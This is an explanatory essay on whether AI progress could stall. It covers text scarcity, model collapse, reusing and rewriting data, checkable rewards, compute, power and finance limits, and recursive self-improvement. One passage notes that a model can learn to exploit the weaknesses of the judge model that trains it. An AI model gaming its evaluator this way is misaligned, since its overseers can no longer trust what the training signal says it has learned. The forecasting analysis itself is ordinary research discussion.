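If demand for training data keeps growing at this rate, new sources of human data won't help for long, because ten times as much text would delay the shortage by only 2.3 years. Villalobos and colleagues calculated that using private messages and closed social media would delay it by about a year and a half, but this would seriously compromise people's privacy. Epoch AI thinks images, audio and video might increase the stock tenfold or more, if models can learn as much from them as from text. Developers could also pay people to write. Ten million people typing all day would produce about 70 trillion words a year, and their wages would total hundreds of billions of dollars.

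The growth may already have slowed, however. Meta trained Llama 3 on 15 trillion tokens in 2024. If the largest training sets had kept growing 2.7-fold a year, they would have passed 100 trillion tokens by 2026, five times the top of the range above. The leading companies don't publish these figures, so their training sets may have kept growing at that rate. But Epoch AI had expected growth to slow as developers moved compute to reasoning training, which needs much less human text.

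Running out of data would not stop progress at once. Villalobos and colleagues considered a developer who has used all 300 trillion tokens and keeps training larger models on the same text. In their simple model, the developer can still gain as much as it would from about 100 times more compute, and then progress plateaus. This is one of the few calculations in the debate that produce a plateau, but it assumes that nobody finds other data or a better way to use the old data.

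### Model collapse

AI itself produces a great deal of text. OpenAI's models were reportedly writing about 100 billion words a day in early 2024, or 36.5 trillion a year. The worry that Cappelen and colleagues mention, that models will fail to learn from such text, goes back to a 2023 study whose final version appeared in *Nature* as *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues, 2024). The experiment went as follows:

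1. The researchers took OPT-125M, a small language model from Meta, and trained it further on Wikipedia articles.
2. They cut the articles into blocks of 64 tokens and had the model continue each block for another 64. This gave them an artificial dataset as large as the original.
3. They trained the next model on the artificial text alone, had it write a dataset for the model after that, and so on.

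They then gave each generation a passage about medieval church towers to continue. The model trained on real articles wrote about churches, with some invented details. The fifth generation produced a long list of languages. The ninth wrote about jackrabbits with black, white, blue, red and yellow tails.

Part of the cause is ordinary sampling. Suppose that one sentence in 10,000 mentions a certain fact, and a model writes 10,000 sentences. Even if the model has learned every frequency perfectly, there is a 37% chance that it never mentions the fact, because (1 − 1/10,000)^10,000 is about 0.37. The next model, trained on those sentences, then can't learn the fact. Rare material disappears first, and over many generations the output becomes more uniform. *Rate of Model Collapse in Recursive Training* (Suresh, Thangaraj and Khandavally, 2024) proved for simple models that the time to forget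 a word is roughly proportional to how often it occurred in the original text. Real language models also make mistakes, which the next generation learns as if they were facts.

The measured damage was milder than the name "model collapse" suggests. In *Position: Model Collapse Does Not Mean What You Think*, Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025) point out that in the 2023 version of the study, perplexity on real text rose at first and then levelled off at 12.5% to 50% above the first model's, an increase in loss of about 0.12 to 0.41. When Shumailov and colleagues kept a random 10% of the original articles in each round of training, performance degraded only slightly. Schaeffer and colleagues also found eight different meanings of "model collapse" in 28 papers, so two researchers could disagree about whether the same results showed collapse.

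The least realistic part of the experiment is that each generation discards the text it started with, which developers have no reason to do. In *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024) trained series of small language models on simple children's stories. Loss rose with every generation when the stories each model wrote replaced the earlier ones, but stayed level or fell when the new stories were added to the old.

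They also worked out a case that is simple enough to solve exactly, linear regression, which predicts a number from a weighted sum of d inputs. The first model learns from T real examples whose answers contain random noise with variance σ². It then produces new answers for the same inputs, with fresh noise, and the next model learns from those. The first model's expected error is

c = σ²d / (T − d − 1).

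After n generations, the expected error is

- c × n, if each new batch replaces the last one;
- c × (1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … + 1/n²), if developers add each new batch to all the earlier ones.

The second sum never exceeds π²/6, or about 1.64, however many generations there are. With 10 inputs, 111 examples and a noise variance of 1, c is 0.1. After 100 generations, the error is 10 under replacement and about 0.16 under addition. The error stays smaller under addition because the i-th batch makes up only 1/i of the accumulated data, so its noise shifts the result by only 1/i as much, and the error depends on the square of that shift.

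This removes the reason to expect models to get steadily worse, as long as developers keep the real data. It doesn't show that models will get better, since the error in the regression case still rises by up to 64%. Even when Gerstgrasser and colleagues kept the real photographs, the error of a model that generates faces crept up, and the model stopped producing features such as glasses. Schaeffer and colleagues also consider the loss of rare cases a real danger. For AI to keep improving after human text runs out, developers need either to get more out of the text they have or to find synthetic data from which models can learn something new.

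### Getting more from the same text

The simplest way to get more out of a limited supply of text is to train on it more than once. *Scaling Laws for Mixture Pretraining Under Data Constraints* (2026) summarizes the standard result, from a 2023 study by Niklas Muennighoff and colleagues: training on the same text about four times works almost as well as using fresh data, further passes give useful gains up to about 16, and the gains stop at around 40.

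In *What Is a Repeated Token Worth?*, Chai and Xiong (2026) measured the decline more closely. In their runs, a token read for the second time was worth between 0.87 and 1.02 times as much as a fresh one. The average value of repeated tokens fell to half after four or five passes for models with little training data for their size, and after about ten for models with a lot. They also found a limit on model size. With 500 million tokens of text, their fitted formula gives the best result for a model of 164 million weights that reads everything 5.3 times. Beyond that point, more compute makes the model's predictions worse because it increasingly memorises its training text.

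That would be a ceiling if everyone had to train models the same way, but Chai and Xiong used only one training recipe. Kim and colleagues tried others, allowing themselves only 200 million tokens but unlimited compute. At first they ran into the same problem. They then strengthened weight decay, a standard technique that discourages memorising by pulling a model's weights towards zero. The best setting for their largest models was over 30 times the usual one, and with it, larger models kept improving. Averaging the predictions of several separately trained models helped further. Kim and colleagues estimate that the ordinary recipe would need 5.17 times as much data to match both changes together, even with infinite compute.

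If training sets grow 2.7 times a year, a 5.17-fold gain in data efficiency would postpone the shortage by only about 20 months, so developers would need a series of such gains. Kim and colleagues' figure comes from tiny datasets, though their fitted curves suggest that the benefit persists with larger ones.

Other researchers have tried changing what the model has to predict. A diffusion language model learns to fill in hidden words anywhere in a passage, so it gets a different exercise each time it sees the same text. Ni, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Diffusion Language Models are Super Data Learners*, trained one on just 1 billion tokens, repeated many times. It scored over 56% on HellaSwag, a test of choosing the sensible ending for a passage, where guessing gets 25%. *What Makes Diffusion Language Models Super Data Learners?* (2025) disputes the explanation, attributing most of the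 benefit to randomly hiding tokens during training and reporting that ordinary models can do as well with similar techniques. If so, developers can get the gain more easily, because they can keep their existing designs.

### Rewriting what people wrote

Synthetic text can also be made by rewriting human documents. Roberts, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Rewriting Scaling Laws for Synthetic Data with Compute and Data Constraints*, using a fixed supply of 5 billion tokens of human text. They trained a model on that text and had it rewrite the documents as tutorials, tables, lists of questions and answers, or mathematical explanations. Then they trained a new model of the same size on a mixture of originals and rewrites. At every size they tried, up to 3 billion weights, the new model beat the best model they could train on the human text alone. It also consistently beat the model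 that had done the rewriting.

This process used no outside information, so a fixed body of text must be able to teach a model more than ordinary training gets out of it. One plausible reason is that a model learns a fact more reliably when it sees the fact in several forms. But rewriting can't supply facts missing from the originals, and nobody knows how many times developers could repeat the process before the gains ran out.

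*It's All Training* (2026), by researchers at the French company PleIAs and several universities, describes a more extreme case. They turned 58,698 Wikipedia articles into almost 80 billion tokens of questions, answers and written-out reasoning, and trained small models on nothing else. Their model with 600 million weights scored 16 to 17 points higher on multiple-choice tests than two models of the same design trained on human documents with equal compute. It was weaker on tests that reward broad knowledge of the web. The models that wrote the synthetic data had themselves learned from far more than Wikipedia, so the result is limited evidence about how AI would develop without human text. But it shows that a small amount of well-prepared text can replace a large amount of ordinary text once a capable model exists to prepare it.

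### Tasks with checkable answers

In some fields, a model can learn without human examples to copy. Reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable results needs only a supply of problems and an automatic check, such as the final score in a game. The new information comes from the check. A model may produce a correct proof partly by luck, but once a proof checker accepts it, the developer knows it is correct and can train on it.

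The clearest example is DeepMind's AlphaZero, which learned chess, shogi and Go in 2017 by playing against itself, starting with only the rules, and beat the strongest existing programs. Language models need human text first, to understand the problems they are given, but their later reasoning training needs very little. Epoch AI reports an estimate that this training for DeepSeek R1, a Chinese model, started from tens of millions of tokens of human-written problems with checkable answers. The model's attempts to solve them came to trillions of tokens, roughly 100,000 times as many.

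Most of what people write about has no such check. No program can reliably determine whether an essay is wise, a legal strategy is sound or a historian has understood a revolution. Some claims, such as a ten-year economic forecast, can be checked only after a long wait, and others need a physical experiment. Researchers are trying to train separate models to judge work in these fields, but a judge trained on human opinions may share human errors, and the model it is used to train can learn to exploit the judge's weaknesses. It is also unclear how far skills from mathematics and programming carry over to other work.

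A shortage of human text would therefore hold back some abilities much more than others, which matters for safety. Breaking into computers is among the easier skills to check, since an attack on a test system either works or fails. Pathogen designs are harder to check, because predictions about a virus have to be confirmed in a laboratory. Persuasion depends on how people react, which companies can partly observe from their users. A plateau caused by a lack of data might leave AI mediocre at judging history but still improving at cyberattacks.

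Villalobos and colleagues expect that AI will eventually have to learn from its own observations and experiments to know more about the world than people do. Collecting data this way could be slow and expensive, but the supply would not run out, because AI could always run another experiment.

### How much do people learn from?

People show that a learner doesn't need trillions of words to reach human-level intelligence. The BabyLM Challenge, a competition to train language models on small datasets, limited entrants to 100 million words because a child has met at most about that many by the age of 13. Llama 3 was trained on 15 trillion tokens, or about 12 trillion words, which is 120,000 times as many. A 13-year-old knows fewer facts than the model, but can reason, plan and pick up a new game in minutes.

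One objection is that children also learn through their senses. Yann LeCun has calculated that a four-year-old has been awake for about 16,000 hours. If the optic nerves carry about 2 megabytes a second, the child has received about 115 terabytes through the eyes alone. Llama 3's training text comes to roughly 60 terabytes, so by this estimate the child has had more data than the model. But most of what the eyes receive is repetitive, since a room looks much the same from one second to the next. Children who are born blind also learn to talk and reason. And if sensory data turns out to be essential, developers can collect it with cameras, microphones and robots, without needing people to write more text.

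The other objection is that evolution trained the brain before birth, over hundreds of millions of years. This is surely right to some extent, since babies are not blank slates. But evolution had to pass on its results through the genome, which has about 3 billion letters. With four possible letters at each position, the genome holds at most 750 megabytes, about 1/80,000 of Llama 3's training text, and much of it has nothing to do with the brain. That is enough space for instructions to build a very good learner, but not for a large store of knowledge.

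Evolution needed an immense number of trials to find those instructions, and people might find it very hard to design a learner as efficient. But designing one would take compute, experiments and ideas, not more human writing. Running out of text would limit developers who train models as they do today, and it would give them a strong reason to look for methods that need less text.

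## Could AI run out of chips, electricity and money?

Designing a model that can learn from less text would take many experiments, and experiments use compute, as does almost everything else developers do to improve models. Companies have increased their compute very quickly since 2020, but simple arithmetic shows that they can't sustain that pace.

Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, updated in November 2026, gives these growth rates:

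| Quantity | Growth per year |
|---|---|
| Compute used to train leading language models | 5 times |
| Cost of training them | 3.5 times |
| Computing power of all AI chips sold | 2.5 times |
| Performance of AI chips per dollar | 1.49 times |

The electrical power that a leading training run draws has also more than doubled every year, as Epoch AI found in earlier work.

Spending has grown 3.5-fold a year, and better chips have contributed a further factor of 1.49. Together they multiply training compute by about 5.2 a year, which accounts for its growth. Most of that growth comes from spending, which can't keep more than tripling every year.

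### When would one run cost 1% of world output?

Poleg, in *The price of the frontier*, uses Epoch AI's database to put the most expensive known training run, as of July 2026, in the hundreds of millions of dollars. Suppose it cost $500 million. The world produces about $120 trillion a year, so 1% of world output is $1.2 trillion, or 2,400 times as much. If the cost grows 3.5 times a year, it gets there after

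ln(2,400) / ln(3.5) ≈ 6.2 years,

in late 2032. Less than four years after that, a single run would cost as much as everything the world produces.

Starting from $200 million or $1 billion moves the date by less than a year, but the growth rate matters more. On Poleg's chart, the record has risen only about tenfold since GPT-4 in 2023, or roughly doubled each year. At that pace, the 1% mark comes in 2037. But the leading companies have published little about their training runs since early 2025, so the true record may be much higher.

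These figures count only energy and the part of the hardware's life that a run uses up, but someone has to pay for the whole system. Vladimir Nesov's forum post *Slowdown After 2028* (2025) puts the cost of a leading training system at $22 billion to $28 billion in 2026, $140 billion in 2028 and $770 billion in 2030. Nesov doubts that anyone will pay $770 billion unless AI has become far more capable by then.

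The leading developers have grown faster than the chip industry by taking a larger share of its output. According to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026), OpenAI's computing power grew about fourfold in 2025, while the world's stock of AI compute tripled. OpenAI and Anthropic together used 15% to 20% of the working stock at the end of that year. If their computing power kept growing at OpenAI's rate and the world's stock kept tripling every year, they would use about 80% of it within five years.

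After that, they could grow only as fast as the total. To keep quadrupling its compute, the industry would have to more than double its capital spending every year, even with better chips. Doubling every year from $1 trillion in 2027 would bring annual spending to $8 trillion by 2030, nearly 7% of present world output. Epoch AI thinks this would be feasible only if AI began to speed up economic growth dramatically.

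Developers are about to lose another source of growth. Training runs have become 1.4 times longer each year, and Epoch AI expects them to reach about nine months around 2027. Runs longer than that make little economic sense because better algorithms and chips appear while the model is still training. If runs stopped getting longer, fivefold growth would fall to about 3.6-fold, unless companies added chips faster to compensate.

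### Electricity and chip factories

In a 2024 study, Epoch AI estimated that a training run could use up to about 2×10²⁹ floating-point operations by 2030, about 10,000 times as many as GPT-4 used. The largest run on record since then, for xAI's model Grok 4, used about 5×10²⁶, according to Epoch AI. The table compares that run with the limits in the 2024 study.

| Possible limit | Largest run by 2030 (operations) | Multiple of Grok 4's run |
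|---|---|---|
| Electricity at one site | 10²⁸ to 3×10²⁹ | 20 to 600 |
| Electricity from sites across the United States | 2×10²⁸ to 2×10³⁰ | 40 to 4,000 |
| Chip manufacture | 10²⁹ to 5×10³⁰ | 200 to 10,000 |
| Delays in moving data | 3×10³⁰ to 10³² | 6,000 to 200,000 |

In the study, Epoch AI expected electricity to run short first. Its estimate was based on Meta's Llama 3.1, which trained on 16,000 H100 chips. Each chip needed up to 1,700 watts, including cooling and other equipment, for a total of 27 megawatts. A run of 2×10²⁹ operations would be 5,000 times as large as Llama's. But by 2030 better chips should do four times as much work per watt, a simpler number format should double that, and training for three times as long would cut the power needed to a third. Together these changes reduce the power needed by a factor of 24, to about 6 gigawatts. In a later forecast with the Electric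 Power Research Institute, Epoch AI gave a range of 4 to 16 gigawatts.

All the AI chips in the world drew tens of gigawatts in mid-2026, about as much as New York state, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*. American power stations can supply around 1,200 gigawatts. Epoch AI also thought that developers could expand gas or solar power quickly within three to five years of deciding to, and that powering the chips would add about 40% to their cost. Bengio and colleagues consider it plausible that energy shortages will cause AI progress to slow or plateau before 2030. Such a plateau would probably last only until the power stations were built.

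The 2024 study also named two bottlenecks in chip production, advanced packaging (which joins the parts of a chip together) and high-bandwidth memory (the fast memory that sits beside the processor). Epoch AI's *Data Insights* confirms that both limited production in 2025. By the 2024 study's central estimate, manufacturers could still supply one developer with the equivalent of 100 million H100 chips for training by 2030.

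The largest data centre today has the equivalent of 1.5 million chips. Epoch AI reports that the record has doubled every seven months since August 2024. At that pace, a single site would reach 100 million in mid-2030. But the total computing power of all chips sold doubles only every nine months, so the largest sites can't keep growing faster than the supply of chips.

### Moving data

A chip can only calculate with data that has reached it, and in a large training run thousands of chips have to exchange results constantly. They process a batch of text, combine their results, adjust the model's weights and start on the next batch. The adjustments have to happen one after another, because each starts from the weights the last one produced.

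Each adjustment takes some minimum time, which limits how many fit into a training run. If that minimum were two seconds, a nine-month run could fit about 12 million adjustments. A developer could use more data by making the batches larger, but beyond a certain size, larger batches add less and less to what the model learns.

*Data movement bottlenecks to large-scale model training* (2024), also from Epoch AI, places the first difficulties at 2×10²⁸ operations and a "latency wall" at 2×10³¹. If training compute kept growing fivefold a year from Grok 4's level, developers would reach the first figure in late 2027 and the second in early 2032. The paper suggests that much larger batches might get past both limits, and faster connections between chips would also help. The wall also depends on how long developers are willing to spend training a model. Competition gives companies good reason not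 to spend ten years on one model, but somebody could do so at some point in the next few thousand years.

### How efficient can chips become?

Between 2010 and 2024, the number of operations that AI chips performed per unit of energy grew about 1.28 times a year. This can't continue forever with present technology. Nearly all chips today use CMOS, a type of transistor circuit that loses energy whenever a transistor switches or a signal travels along a wire. In 2023, Anson Ho and colleagues estimated from the physics of these losses that CMOS chips could become roughly 200 times more efficient than the best chips of that time. At the 2010–2024 growth rate, chipmakers would reach that limit in the mid-2040s.

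This is a real physical limit, though a different kind of hardware might avoid it. For safety, it matters more how much AI people could run below that limit. The world generates about 3,400 gigawatts of electricity on average, enough for two billion H100s at 1,700 watts each. By Carlsmith's estimate, one H100 probably does enough calculation to match a human brain, given the right software. So even at today's efficiency, the world's electricity could run roughly two billion human-level systems, and at the CMOS limit it could run hundreds of billions. If Carlsmith's estimate is about right, the limit that chips' energy efficiency puts on AI is far too high to protect humanity.

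### Dettmers and Fu

Tim Dettmers, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University known for making AI models run on less hardware, argues in *Why AGI Will Not Happen* (2025) that physical limits will prevent AGI. In a passage reproduced in *Quoting Tim Dettmers* (2025), he complains that people discuss superintelligence and scaling like philosophical thought experiments and forget that "computation is physical". He blames this on a mixture of Oxford philosophy and San Francisco Bay Area rationality culture.

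Dettmers appeared on the MAD Podcast episode *The End of GPU Scaling?* (2026) with Dan Fu, a computer scientist at the University of California San Diego and the company Together AI, who had written a reply to him. Dettmers's main claim was that GPUs, the chips most AI runs on, will no longer improve meaningfully. He pointed to diminishing returns and to the von Neumann bottleneck, the delay caused by moving data between where a computer stores it and where it does its calculations.

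The H100 can do around 10¹⁵ operations a second but reads only about 3.35 trillion bytes a second from its memory, so it has to do about 300 operations with every byte to run at full speed. When a language model writes a token for a single user, it uses each weight, which typically takes up two bytes, for one multiplication and one addition. At that rate of one operation per byte, the chip sits idle more than 99% of the time while it waits for data. Companies reduce the waste by serving many users at once, so that the chip reads each weight once for all of them.

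Fu sees the same waste as room for improvement. In Together AI's *Research POV* (2025), he notes that leading training runs often use only about 20% of their chips' theoretical capacity, and often less than 10% is used when models answer users. He also argues that today's models are a poor guide to what today's hardware can do, because developers trained them on older chips and the effect of clusters of more than 100,000 of the latest chips had yet to appear.

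The formula that Epoch AI uses to estimate the cost of a training run shows how much better use of chips could save:

cost = operations / (peak operations per second × utilisation × 3,600) × price per chip-hour.

Utilisation is the fraction of the chip's peak speed that the run achieves. Raising it from 20% to 60% would cut the cost to a third. But it can't exceed 100%, so the most anyone could gain in training is a factor of five, which is one year's growth at the recent rate. Fu is right that developers could get more out of their present hardware, but this gives them only a little more time.

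Dettmers's claim about chips is doubtful so far. Epoch AI finds that performance per dollar hardly changed from 2023 to mid-2024, then roughly doubled as Nvidia's Blackwell chips replaced the H100. Some recent gains come from storing numbers less precisely, with 8 or 4 binary digits instead of 16, and chipmakers can't repeat that step many more times.

The larger problem is that AGI might not require better chips. At Carlsmith's estimate of 10¹⁵ operations a second, a brain performs about 10²⁴ operations in thirty years. GPT-4's training took about 20 times as many, and Grok 4's about 500 times as many. If the estimate is roughly right, developers already have enough compute for human-level intelligence and lack only the method. If the brain does a million times more calculation than that, which Carlsmith considered unlikely, hardware would be a much more serious obstacle. Dettmers's argument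 is a good reason to expect less from scaling up present methods, but to rule out AGI he would have to show that no better method exists. He still expects AI to be useful, and on the podcast he advised people to "use agents or be left behind".

### How much would a slowdown delay AI?

Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, tried to measure the effect. They used METR's time horizon, the length of task that AI can complete half the time, and assumed that it depends on training compute multiplied by A, the efficiency of the algorithms. They took the growth of A from a standard economic model of ideas:

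dA/dt ∝ A^(1−β) × E^λ.

E is the compute researchers have for experiments, and the positive parameter λ sets how much additional compute speeds up their work. β, also positive, sets how strongly past progress slows further percentage gains, because new ideas become harder to find. Compute and the time horizon both grew at steady exponential rates from 2019 to 2025, and under this model that means their growth rates are proportional. If compute went from quadrupling each year to doubling, which is half the rate on a logarithmic scale, the time horizon would take 14 months to double instead of 7.

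Whitfill and colleagues then applied OpenAI's spending plans, in which compute grows more slowly after about 2028. Under those plans, AI that completes month-long tasks half the time arrives in 2033 instead of 2029. The delay is seven years for AI that succeeds 80% of the time. More demanding milestones are delayed longer because more of the progress towards them falls in the slow period.

The model's dates are already outdated, because METR's more recent doubling time of about three months would bring the time horizon to a working month of 167 hours around the start of 2027. The faster trend is also a reason to doubt the model's assumption that the time horizon always grows in proportion to compute. Another assumption is that only compute limits research, which rules out rapid progress by AI systems that do the research themselves.

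Even so, the model does not produce a ceiling. If E stopped growing, A would keep rising indefinitely, but more slowly. Whitfill and colleagues estimate that algorithms improve about 3.5-fold a year. If E stopped growing at that point and β were 1, A would grow by the same amount each year instead of the same percentage. After ten years, algorithms would be about 13 times as efficient, compared with 275,000 times if the 3.5-fold growth had continued.

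Hardware would also keep improving if spending stopped growing. Nesov calculates that training systems could become about 2,000 times more powerful between 2022 and 2028. If spending then stayed level, compute would grow only as fast as chips got cheaper, about 1.4 times a year, and another 2,000-fold increase would take until about 2050. A commenter on Nesov's post expected growth of 1.56 times a year, because factories would still expand, which would shorten the wait to around 17 years. Another commenter guessed, with low confidence, that if companies froze both compute and hiring, algorithmic progress would take two or three years to slow by half.

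### If investment collapsed

Growth could also end much more suddenly. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports that the largest cloud companies were on course to spend $770 billion on capital projects in 2026 and over $1 trillion in 2027. Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* adds that this spending was on track to exceed the cash their businesses bring in by the third quarter of 2026, so they would need to borrow or draw on savings. The Bank of England has warned that debt-funded AI investment could threaten financial stability. Some of the financing is circular, as when a chipmaker invests in a developer that then buys its chips, so trouble at one company could spread to others.

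Opinions differ on how soon money will become the main constraint. The Information describes capital, not compute, as the primary bottleneck, and reports that Nvidia's chief executive estimates a gigawatt of capacity can cost $50 billion. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) examined how Anthropic has paid for its expansion and concluded that finance is unlikely to be the immediate obstacle. Anthropic's annualized income rose from $9 billion to $30 billion in the first quarter of 2026. But lenders and shareholders are betting on years of further growth, and a few disappointing quarters could change their minds.

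A crash would bankrupt some companies and stop many building projects, but the finished data centres would remain. Epoch AI estimates that a one-gigawatt data centre costs $38 billion to build and only $0.9 billion a year to operate, so anyone who bought one from a bankrupt owner would have a strong reason to keep it running. By the end of 2025 manufacturers had sold AI chips equivalent to about 20 million H100s. Working together for a year at 30% of their peak speed, those chips could do about 2×10²⁹ operations, as many as the training run that Epoch AI projected for 2030 in a 2024 study. They would be hard to gather into one system and would eventually wear out, but researchers could do a great deal with even a small part of them.

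New chips would also keep arriving. Suppose spending on chips fell by 80% and never recovered, while performance per dollar continued to rise 1.49-fold a year. Annual sales of computing power would drop to a fifth of their old level, then recover in about four years. In practice the recovery would probably take longer, because chipmakers pay for their research out of sales. If chips also stopped improving, the reduced spending would still be enough to replace some old chips each year, and researchers could keep using the available chips to test new algorithms.

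## Could AI systems that do AI research get past the limits?

Forecasts of when text, chips or money will run short mostly assume that people do the research. If AI did the research, ways to learn from less text or train on fewer chips might come much sooner. In the 1960s the mathematician I. J. Good imagined a machine that could far surpass any person at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one of those activities, so this machine could design a better machine, which could then design an even better one. Good concluded that there would "unquestionably be an 'intelligence explosion'".

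Chalmers gives a more exact version of this argument, with a chain of machines in which gains stay at least proportionate. Cappelen and colleagues think recursive self-improvement could start earlier, with AI of roughly human intelligence, but they call exponential growth a risk rather than a certainty.

To get past a technical plateau, automated researchers would only have to overcome the barriers that stopped human researchers, even if that took centuries. This requires much less than an intelligence explosion, which would carry AI far past human level within months or years.

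### Thorstad's objections

The philosopher David Thorstad argues in detail against an intelligence explosion in *Against the singularity hypothesis* (2024). He accepts for the sake of argument that AI may come close to human intelligence, but disputes that self-improving AI would then quickly become orders of magnitude more intelligent than people. In a model of Bostrom's that he criticises, intelligence takes 7.5 months to double. It reaches a thousand times its starting level just over ten months after that, and heads for infinity within days. Thorstad thinks a claim this extraordinary needs very strong evidence, and that extending a past trend doesn't provide it. For example, world population once grew so fast that a model from 1960 predicted it would reach infinity in 2026. It is actually a little over eight billion, and the projections Thorstad cites have it levelling off at around 11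 billion by 2100.

Thorstad's next objection is that good ideas get harder to find. He compares research to fishing in a deep pond, where the easy fish go first and each later catch takes longer. In the 1950s, a billion dollars of drug research (adjusted for inflation) produced more than forty approved drugs in the United States. By the 2000s, the same amount produced less than one. In *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020), Nicholas Bloom and colleagues found the same pattern in computer chips. Between 1971 and 2014, the industry kept Moore's law going only by increasing its research effort 18-fold. Thorstad argues that using AI as the researcher would not help, because the remaining ideas are harder to find no matter who is looking.

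This is convincing, but falling productivity alone doesn't show whether self-improvement would speed up or slow down. Over those 43 years, the number of transistors on a chip doubled about 21 times, while research effort grew 18-fold, or just over four doublings. Each doubling of effort therefore produced about five doublings of transistors. If better chips had supplied the extra effort themselves, progress would have accelerated despite falling productivity. Instead, companies had to hire people and raise money, so the pace only held steady.

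Chalmers offers little evidence that gains stay proportionate. He pointed out that a relatively small difference in ability let Alan Turing design a computer, while an average person would have designed nothing of importance. Thorstad answers that this one case can't show that gains will continue through many rounds of improvement, because it comes from the start of computing, when the easy discoveries were still available. He adds that many of Turing's contemporaries were more intelligent than Turing but much worse at designing intelligent systems.

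Thorstad also expects bottlenecks. If a fraction p of some work becomes s times faster and the rest does not change, the whole becomes faster by a factor of

1 / ((1 − p) + p/s).

When p is 0.9, the result never exceeds 10, however large s becomes. Commenters on an analysis by Thomas Kwa, a researcher at METR, applied similar reasoning to AI companies. If researchers spend half their time on work other than coding, and nothing can substitute for that work, even infinitely fast coding could at most double the useful code they produce.

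Such a cap depends on which tasks people still have to do, and it rises whenever AI takes over another one. Even a speedup capped at tenfold would fit a century of research into a decade. A single hard-to-remove bottleneck may well prevent an intelligence explosion within months, but it would cause a plateau only if no one ever removed it.

He also expects limited physical resources to slow growth. The smallest transistors are only about ten times as wide as an atom, and new chip factories cost billions of dollars. These constraints are real, but chips could probably run a dangerous amount of AI well before reaching their physical limits.

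Finally, Thorstad argues that intelligence grows more slowly than the resources that go into it. Neil Thompson and colleagues found that exponential increases in computing power brought only linear gains in chess, Go, protein folding, weather prediction and oil reservoir modelling. The number of transistors in the best chips rose about 33 million times between 1972 and 2022, but few people would say computers became 33 million times more intelligent.

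The problem with this argument is that whether improvement is linear depends on the unit. Chess players measure strength in Elo points, and a gain of 400 points multiplies a player's odds of winning by ten. A program that gains 400 points a decade therefore improves linearly in Elo but exponentially in its odds. Thorstad asks his opponents for a measure of intelligence that has grown exponentially. METR's measure of task length, first published in 2025, is a plausible candidate, but it has problems of its own. The choice of unit also matters less for survival than for an explosion, because the danger level D is a threshold that AI could also reach through linear improvement.

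### A simple model of diminishing returns

Bostrom describes the speed of improvement with a fraction. On top is the quality-weighted effort that goes into improving AI, and on the bottom is the effort needed for each unit of improvement. Suppose that AI does all the research, so that effort is proportional to its level, A. Suppose also that each unit of improvement gets harder in proportion to A^δ, where δ measures how fast returns diminish. In suitable units, the speed of progress is then

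dA/dt = A / A^δ = A^(1−δ).

If A starts at 1 and time runs in years, the solution is A = (1 + δt)^(1/δ), or e^t when δ is zero. The table shows how much the growth of A depends on δ.

| δ | Type of growth | A after 10 years | A after 3,000 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | Explosive | Infinite after 2 years | – |
| 0 | Exponential | 22,000 | More than 10^1,300 |
| 0.5 | Slowing in percentage terms | 36 | 2.3 million |
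| 1 | The same amount each year | 11 | 3,001 |
| 2 | A smaller amount each year | 4.6 | 77 |

The top two rows can't describe the real world for long, since nothing physical becomes infinite or grows by a factor of 10^1,300. Thorstad's objections are good reasons to expect δ will be above zero sooner or later. But A keeps rising without bound for every δ in the table, so diminishing returns alone can rule out an explosion but not the eventual arrival of dangerous AI.

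AI progress has a ceiling only if the returns to research fall to zero. A model can include this by multiplying the speed of progress by (1 − A/C), where A is the current level of AI and C is the ceiling. Progress then looks normal while A is far below C and slows toward zero as A approaches C. The extra factor is justified only if some fact about the world limits progress, such as the existence of a best possible algorithm. Evidence that ideas are getting harder to find is not enough to show that such a limit exists.

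Very steep diminishing returns could protect humanity for a few thousand years even without a ceiling. If δ were 10, A would not triple in 3,000 years. Nobody knows where D lies on the same scale, so we can't tell whether the 77-fold rise in the last row would be safe. The model also leaves out new chips and human researchers, which would add to progress.

### How large are the returns?

Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, has tried to work out whether returns are high enough for an explosion. In *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson consider a case in which AI improves its own software while the supply of chips stays fixed. The outcome depends on r, the number of times software efficiency doubles when research effort doubles. Software that is twice as efficient can run twice as many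 automated researchers on the same chips. If r is above 1, each doubling of research effort therefore leads to more than one further doubling of effort, and progress accelerates.

In the growth model, if outside effort grows at a steady rate, A eventually grows 1/(1 + δ) times as fast, so r = 1/(1 + δ) and δ = 1/r − 1. If r is above 1, δ is below zero.

In 2024, researchers at Epoch AI estimated r for several kinds of software whose improvement people had tracked for years. In *How Quick and Big Would a Software Intelligence Explosion Be?* (2025), Davidson and Tom Houlden made a judgement about AI as a whole, giving r a median of 1.2 and a range from 0.4 to 3.6. The table lists these figures beside Bloom and colleagues' evidence on chips and the American economy.

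| What improved | r (approximate) | δ | If AI supplied the effort, progress would |
|---|---|---|---|
| The American economy as a whole | 0.3 | 2.1 | Slow down |
| AI software, low end of Davidson and Houlden's range | 0.4 | 1.5 | Slow down |
| Stockfish, a chess program | 0.8 | 0.25 | Slow down |
| AI software, Davidson and Houlden's median | 1.2 | −0.2 | Accelerate |
| Image recognition | 1.4 | −0.3 | Accelerate |
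| Programs that solve logic puzzles (SAT solvers) | 3.5 | −0.7 | Accelerate |
| Computer chips | 5 | −0.8 | Accelerate |

All of these estimates are rough because nobody records "research effort" directly. Economists count researchers, papers or spending instead, and the answer depends on which they choose. Davidson and Houlden's range runs from well below 1 to well above it, so it is consistent with either an explosion or no explosion. They thought it about 60% likely that automated research would compress more than three years of AI progress into one year, and about 20% likely that it would compress more than ten.

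For AI to plateau, r would have to end up close to zero, and none of the estimates is that low. This is only weak evidence against a plateau, because r might stay high for decades and then collapse near a ceiling. Davidson and Houlden assume that software efficiency has a limit, but they place it several orders of magnitude beyond the first systems that could fully automate AI research. On their assumptions, the limit would come too late to keep AI at human level.

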